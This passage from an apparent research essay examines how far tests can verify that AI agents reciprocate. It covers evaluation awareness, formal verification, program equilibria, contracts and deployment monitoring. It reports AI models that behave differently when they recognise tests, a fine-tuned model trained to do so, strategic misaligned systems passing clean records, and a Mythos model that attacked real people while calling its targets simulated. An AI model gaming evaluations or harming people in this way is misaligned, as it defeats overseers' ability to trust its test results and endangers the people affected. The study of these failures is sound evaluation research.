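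Cherep and colleagues disagree with Tilli mainly over the unit of study. They think it should be the agent in its environment, because an agent's tendencies change around other agents. A cautious agent may take risks once it has competitors, so measuring its caution alone would mislead. On reciprocity their argument is the stronger one, because nobody can observe forgiveness without a partner who has done something to forgive. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, which makes a version of Tilli's argument, partly meets this objection by including "interactive properties that only manifest in relation to other agents". Researchers could sensibly combine the two approaches by using an agent's properties to predict how it will treat new partners, then testing those predictions in games with real partners.

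### What does evaluation awareness add to the problem?

The Melting Pot winner that recognised the tester's partners did so with a hand-written rule, but such behaviour can also arise without a programmer. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) recall an experiment with digital organisms. The experimenters wanted to avoid organisms that replicated fast, so they checked replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those, so the tests were misleading even though the organisms had no plan to evade them.

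Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the problem a formal statement. He is concerned with alignment, roughly whether a system follows the intended norms in all circumstances, but the argument applies equally to reciprocity. It uses these definitions:

- An evaluation regime E is a test procedure that can produce only a finite set of histories, H_E.
- A hypothesis θ specifies how the agent would behave everywhere. It implies a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the chance of action a after history h when the agent also has information z, such as the wording of a prompt.
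- An agent is evaluation-aware if its policy depends on some z that correlates with the regime.
- A hypothesis is verifiable under E if no other hypothesis implies the same distribution of test results.

The theorem assumes that the tester observes behaviour only on H_E, that some of the possible policies depend on z, and that there are two hypotheses whose policies agree on H_E and differ elsewhere. No test using regime E can then tell those two hypotheses apart, however the tester scores the results.

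The last assumption nearly implies the conclusion by itself, so the theorem alone restates the earlier argument that different strategies can pass the same finite suite.

Trying every sequence of partner moves in a short game shows everything a deterministic agent would do in that game only if its moves depend only on the history of play. If they also depend on signs of a test, and those signs are present in every test game, the tester can cover every history and still not know what the agent does after the same histories in ordinary use.

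The paper also limits how far the two can diverge. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test or in deployment, with the two equally likely. Let V be the largest possible difference between test and deployment in the probability of any action. Then:

V ≤ √(2I)

Suppose the only sign available lets an agent guess correctly 55% of the time whether it is being tested or deployed. Then I is about 0.005, and the agent's rate of cooperation can differ between testing and deployment by at most 10 percentage points. If it can guess correctly 75% of the time, the limit is about 51 points. The bound is a good reason to make tests realistic, but it depends on everything the agent observes, including its partner. If deployed partners play in ways that no partner in the suite does, the agent can tell from their moves alone that it is deployed.

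As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, on about 1,500 examples to give one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced a deployment. On new prompts it gave the right label every time. Anyone who saw only its responses to the evaluation prompts would have taken it for a model that always gives the first label.

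But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Two-thirds of its answers contained neither label, and nearly all the rest contained the evaluation label, whichever setting the instructions described. He takes this as further evidence that good behaviour in a fixed test reveals little about the underlying policy. The result also shows that the model had learned to respond to particular wording rather than to recognise tests in general. A tester who varied the wording would have noticed the problem.

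He also uses the demonstration to answer the objection that training favours simple policies and so would rule out conditional ones. This answer is only partly convincing, because his training data required the model to behave differently in the two settings, while the objection concerns differences that the data do not require. The small arithmetic networks of Papazov and colleagues, which usually learned the correct rule, are more relevant to that objection. The demonstration shows that a model can be trained to behave differently under evaluation, but how often this happens when nobody trains for it remains an empirical question.

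Santos-Grueiro claims only that a pass places an agent in a class of policies that behave alike under the test. He does not claim that good behaviour implies deception or that testing is useless.

### How much is a clean record worth if the agent is strategic?

Kovařík and colleagues address the question with a deliberately simple numerical model. A company tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it never misbehaves, uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would prefer to write insecure code once deployed. In a partner test, the misaligned assistant can be read as an agent that would prefer to exploit cooperative partners.

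Everything depends on what a misaligned system can do. The third column below follows from the second by Bayes' rule:

| Misaligned system | Chance it passes all 1,000 tests | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Misbehaviour in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves 1% of the time, whatever the setting | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Strategic, cannot tell tests from deployment | 37% | 27% | 10 |
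| Strategic, can always tell | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

Most people read a clean record as in the first row, where 1,000 passes look like overwhelming evidence that the system is aligned. In the second row, the system chooses how often to misbehave by weighing the gain against the risk of failing a test, and the best rate is about one time in 1,000. The same clean record is then rather weak evidence of alignment. The tests still do some good in that case, because they force a misaligned system to behave well nearly all the time, but in the last row they achieve nothing.

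Systems that can sometimes tell tests from deployment are harder to analyse. If deployment is often recognisable, a strategic system may do best to behave well whenever it is unsure. It then passes every test, however many are run. If only tests are recognisable, a system that is unsure may misbehave, and additional tests can catch it. Kovařík and colleagues also point out that a test is limited by the evaluator's ability to recognise harm.

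They warn against reading these models as forecasts. The modelled system is perfectly rational and cares only about what happens after deployment, and there is no evidence that agents trained to reciprocate are like that. However, some of these agents do seem able to consider whether they are being tested.

In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That Chinese news report covers findings the UK AI Security Institute published in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). So testers can't assume that this model never considers whether it is being tested.

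A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model thinks it is being tested, which is what a tester needs. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, testers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

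In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether that was due to improved training or awareness of the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had already faced the same difficulty with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

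Bad behaviour in a test is more reliable evidence of an agent's disposition than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. By the same reasoning, an agent that exploits a cooperative partner in a test should fail, whether or not it thought the partner was real.

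### Don't we judge people on finite evidence too?

We call a colleague fair after working with them for a year or two because fairness best explains what we have seen, even though infinitely many other characters would fit the same record. A defender of partner tests can reasonably ask for the same standard. Evidence underdetermines every scientific theory, and scientists respond by preferring the hypothesis that explains varied results and predicts new ones.

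This is a good reply, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a tester begins by giving equal weight to reciprocity and the four rival explanations, all of which predict a pass on the ordinary suite. The tester then runs the four separating tests. Each explanation gives a 90% chance of passing each test, except that the rival which the test targets gives only 10%. If the agent passes all four, the probabilities become:

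| Explanation | Before, or after more ordinary games | After passing the four tests | The same, if an aware agent recognises every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 20% | 69% | 43% |
| Self-interest | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| Memory | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| Too little skill | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| Evaluation awareness | 20% | 8% | 43% |

The starting weights are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Repeating the ordinary suite changes nothing, while four well-chosen tests make reciprocity by far the most probable explanation. The method fails for the agent in the last column, which behaves well in every test it recognises. That agent is as likely as a reciprocator to pass such tests, so they can't change the odds between the two, however varied they are.

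A theory of why the agent reciprocates can help, because it affects how probable a reciprocal disposition is before testing as well as what the agent is predicted to do. Reciprocity is less surprising if designers trained the agent with many kinds of partner and rewarded it for resuming cooperation after mistakes than if they rewarded points alone. If the designers then correctly predict how the agent will treat a new partner in an unfamiliar game, this supports the theory in a way that a good score on the original test suite could not.

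We already have much of this theory for people. We know roughly how they grow up and what they want, and we have met enough of them to know how often a colleague who seems fair turns out to be a fraud. We also see them when they have no reason to think anyone is assessing them, and keeping up a pretence for years is tiring and risky. Even so, psychologists have long argued over how well honesty in one setting predicts honesty in another.

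We lack most of that background for trained agents. We have no long history of how similar agents later behaved, so we can't say how often one with a good test record goes on to exploit its partners. Their abilities can be uneven in ways that people's rarely are, so inferring one skill from another is risky. Their training may have included the games used in the test. A new prompt can change their behaviour more than a new job changes a colleague's, and an update can replace the agent while its name stays the same.

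Testers can copy an agent, restart it at any point in a game, and replay the same history with a single detail changed, which nobody can do with a colleague.

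## What evidence beyond partner tests could make reciprocity verifiable?

A developer can read an agent's code, copy it and record what happens inside its network. A stranger about to deal with the same agent usually sees only a name and a series of moves or messages. What can count as verification therefore depends on who has to verify:

| Evidence | What a developer can do | What a stranger can do |
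|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Read it | Read it, if someone publishes it |
| Internal states of a network | Record and alter them | Nothing, without access to the network |
| Formal proof | Produce one, if the network is small enough | Check one, if the network is public |
| Contract or mediator | Build it into a platform | Read the terms |
| Deployment record | Examine every interaction | Examine whatever someone publishes |

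An outside auditor falls somewhere between the developer and a stranger. Unlike the developer, strangers also have to identify the agent, because even a perfect proof about an agent is useless to them if they can't tell whether that agent is the one they're dealing with.

### Reading the rule

Some agents, such as Lerer and Peysakhovich's, follow a switching rule that takes only a few lines of code, and reading it settles questions that no number of games could. Their rule only compares a running total of the partner's estimated gains with a threshold, so it has no branch for a secret six-move trigger. Reading can also expose a bad agent quickly. The winning Melting Pot entry's rule for the prisoner's dilemma never used a partner's past moves, which is obvious from a description of the rule but not from the entry's score.

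However, the running total is a sum of estimates from simulations played by learned policies. Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a partner really gains 1 point a turn by stealing coins. With accurate estimates, the agent starts punishing after five turns. If the partner moves in ways that were absent from the policies' training and the estimates come out at zero, the agent never punishes. If the estimates are too high, the agent punishes a cooperative partner for playing in an unusual style.

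Inspection therefore lets a tester ask whether the agent's estimates are accurate, which is easier to answer than whether the agent reciprocates. The tester can check an estimate by playing on from the same position many times and measuring what the partner gains. Only a finite sample of positions can be checked this way, but each check has a clear right answer.

Inspecting an agent's rule can also reveal its assumptions. For example, Morri and colleagues' rule uses the agent's own rewards to judge the partner's, which may fail when the players value things differently.

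### Looking inside a network

Most trained agents have no such rule to read, but a developer can look for traces of one in the network's memory. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) did this in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, with agents trained to play the kitchen game Overcooked. The agents' partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. An agent could not observe these speeds directly, but it could tell its partner which job to do, so it got more reward if it worked out which job the partner was better at. Its training did not directly reward it for modelling partners.

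The researchers recorded the agent's memory, a list of 128 numbers, while it played with 46 partners in five kitchens. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the partner's speed at one of the jobs. If a probe succeeds, the memory contains information about the partner's speed in a form that is easy to read out.

At the start of a game, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. They did best on agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs. They did much worse on agents that had trained with the same variety but couldn't assign jobs, worse even than on agents that had trained with only one partner.

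The agents' behaviour was consistent with this. When the researchers swapped a partner halfway through a game for one with the opposite strengths, the agent moved the new partner to the other job and soup production recovered. Agents that couldn't see their partners still delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game if they had trained with varied partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

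This is good evidence that a network can learn to represent its partner without being told to, but much weaker evidence about how it uses that information. The agents trained with a single partner had no need to tell partners apart, yet the probes could still read something about partner speed from their memories. The researchers tested the probes on new games with the same 46 partners, so we don't know how well the probes would work with a new partner.

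More importantly, an agent can represent its partner without reciprocating. Players in Overcooked share one reward, so these agents never had to decide whether to return a favour or punish a theft. A good model of a partner is also useful for cheating them. The Southampton programs and the Melting Pot winner both tracked who their partners were and used this to treat outsiders worse.

Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that an agent's trustworthiness depends on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions, as well as on its behaviour. To study how it uses that knowledge, a developer would have to intervene on the agent. They could find the numbers inside it that seem to record whether a partner has returned to cooperation, overwrite them mid-game, and see whether the agent's next move changes. If it does, they have learned something about why the agent forgives, which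 a list of moves can't show. They would still have to repeat the experiment across many game histories.

### What can formal verification prove?

Formal verification can prove that a network meets a condition on every input in a set, instead of testing only a sample. The user specifies the set and the condition that the network's output must meet. The software then proves that the condition always holds, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. For instance, a tester could check whether an agent defects whenever its partner has just defected, whatever else the agent observes.

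The most mature tools check a single decision at a time, according to Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Even that can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reporting on an annual contest between the tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. They add that many methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can change with the software that runs the network.

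Reciprocity depends on history, so checking one decision is not enough. If the agent sees only the last two rounds, the tester can try every possible two-round history without special software. If the agent has a recurrent memory, the verification software must also work out which memory states can arise in play. If it includes states that can't arise, it can report violations that would never happen, and if it leaves out states that can, its proof doesn't establish that the agent always reciprocates.

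Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tackle this by sampling. They record the memory states that occur during training and use them to train a classifier that recognises which states are feasible in a given situation. Then they generate up to a million random states, keep those that the classifier accepts, and count how often the agent would choose a bad action, such as one leading to a collision. They compared this with an exact calculation that used the same classifier:

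| Task | Numbers in memory | Exact method | Sampling method | Bad actions, by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 grid | 4 | 3.6 minutes | 0.03 seconds | 1.4% |
| Navigation, 8×8 grid | 8 | 17.5 minutes | 0.02 seconds | 13.4% |
| Navigation, 16×16 grid | 12 | Unfinished after 45 minutes | 0.02 seconds | 0.8% |
| Two agents pushing a box | 32 | Not applicable | 0.05 seconds | 1.7% |

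The second row is a useful warning because those agents had performed well in training. But the percentages are shares of memory states, not of games or partners. They also have error margins of one to three percentage points, so the method could easily miss a rare trigger.

A more basic gap is that the classifier learns what is feasible from histories that occurred in training. A new kind of partner could put the agent into a memory state that was absent from training and that the classifier would reject as impossible. The certificate would then omit exactly the histories that a partner suite omits. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the certificate depends on how well training covered the feasible histories.

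*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a framework for checking statements about one or more agents with memory. The statements are written in temporal logic, a language for describing how events follow one another, so a tester could express reciprocity as "whenever the partner defects and then cooperates twice, the agent cooperates in the next round". The framework can handle some statements with no time limit, but only for systems small enough to analyse. As of July 2026, Marzari and colleagues still listed recurrent policies, multi-agent systems and Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, as open challenges. Their definition for several agents covers only fully cooperative teams, and they expect strategic opponents to make the problem harder.

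Even the 128-number memory of Weis and colleagues' agents is four times the size of the largest memory Marzari and Marchesini tested. For now, someone who needs a proof covering every partner should probably deploy something simpler, such as a hand-written rule or an agent known to have few enough states for a complete test suite.

### What if the agents can read each other?

Two agents could also inspect each other directly. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a situation in which players submit programs that can read one another's code and no player could gain by submitting a different program.

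The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 points each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can therefore gain by switching, even though there is no later round in which to retaliate.

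Comparing code is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A program called DupocBot avoids this by searching for a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

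Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the proof-length limit is high enough, even though each waits for a proof about the other. If a short proof of mutual cooperation existed, both would find it and cooperate. It is therefore provable that if mutual cooperation has a short proof, it happens. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists, and both programs find it.

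No partner can exploit DupocBot, because it never cooperates without a proof that the other program will too, but DupocBot can exploit others. CupodBot, for example, cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when the two meet, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. DupocBot therefore fails to reciprocate, taking 5 points from a partner whose cooperation it could not prove.

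Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with partial information. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removes. With eight programs and information about behaviour, full cooperation became stable at a sharp threshold of transparency. The threshold was 0.14 for programs that required at least 50% confidence that they faced a suitable partner, 0.48 for those that required 80%, and full transparency for those that required certainty. Agents may therefore be able to cooperate on imperfect evidence if they accept some risk.

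One of their theorems applies directly to partner suites. If each player can replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, and neither player randomises, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. They give black-box testing as an example, since a player whose program is known only from test results can change what it does in any untested case.

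Mutual inspection is hard to apply to neural networks. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that proving anything about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible. Two copies of a network could in principle use CliqueBot's method, which is to compare their weights and cooperate if they match, without understanding how the network works. But the same weights can behave differently under different instructions, and most companies keep their weights secret.

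Language models may also trust poor evidence. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes experiments in which models received a score for their similarity to their partner. They generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from meaningful tests or arbitrary controls.

### Making cooperation pay

A platform operator may not need to know an agent's dispositions if the platform can make cooperation in the agent's interest. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. They told six language models to maximise their own points and tested them in every combination, collecting more than 50,000 decisions.

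The arrangements worked as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round, and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent history. A longer version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players could let a mediator move for them, knowing in advance what it would do depending on who else had delegated.
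- **Contracts.** Players could agree to payments that depended on their moves.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

A contract can make cooperating the better move even for an agent that cares only about its own points. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a player who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 points instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0. Cooperating therefore earns more than defecting, whatever the other player does.

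In the results below, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened in a simulation where models that earned more became more common:

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short history | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, longer history | 0.23 | Not calculated |
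| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an arrangement, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost all the time. The same models cooperated much more under contracts and usually explained their choices in terms of their own gain. This is encouraging for platform designers, but it gives a stranger no reassurance about how these models would behave elsewhere, because the cooperation depends on a contract that somebody has to enforce.

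An arrangement does not guarantee cooperation either. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each arrangement can support a cooperative outcome that no player gains by abandoning, though repetition and reputation do so only if another round is likely enough. But everyone defecting is also stable.

The reputation results matter most to anyone who hopes that a good public record will be enough. Models did not reward good records. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They did punish bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. Tewolde cautions that the study tested particular versions of each arrangement, and that the reputation systems gave the models no way to agree on how to interpret a history. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

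### Watching the agent after release

Monitoring an agent in use adds every new partner to the test suite. These partners come from the population the agent actually deals with, so the test population no longer differs from the real one. Monitoring can also catch an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test, unless the agent can tell that it is being monitored. If an agent reciprocates with 300 independent partners in deployment, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, provided that future partners resemble past ones.

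The record is harder to interpret than a test result because a tester who wrote a partner's script knows whether its defection was deliberate, but an operator reading a log may not. Three hundred accounts could also belong to one company running copies of the same program, which would make them closer to one partner than to 300. Monitoring finds a failure only after it has harmed some partner, so it works best when the first few failures do little harm and the operator can withdraw the agent quickly.

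The bound no longer holds when the operator updates the agent, because the new version has no record with any partner. If an agent meets 100 new partners a month and is updated monthly, the bound for the current version never falls below about 3%, even with no failures. A new prompt, a longer visible history or access to a new tool can matter as much as new weights.

After an update, the developer can still use old records by replaying each recorded history to the new version and checking whether it makes the same moves. If it makes a different move, the replay has to stop there, since nobody knows how the partner would have responded. If all the moves match, that shows the update preserved the agent's behaviour in those histories, which is again a suite claim.

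A public record of an agent's behavior should identify the agent's version as well as its name. An operator could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, prompt and settings alongside the record, and a trusted third party could confirm that the running agent matches it. This doesn't help with an agent that keeps learning from its partners, since its record always describes earlier versions.
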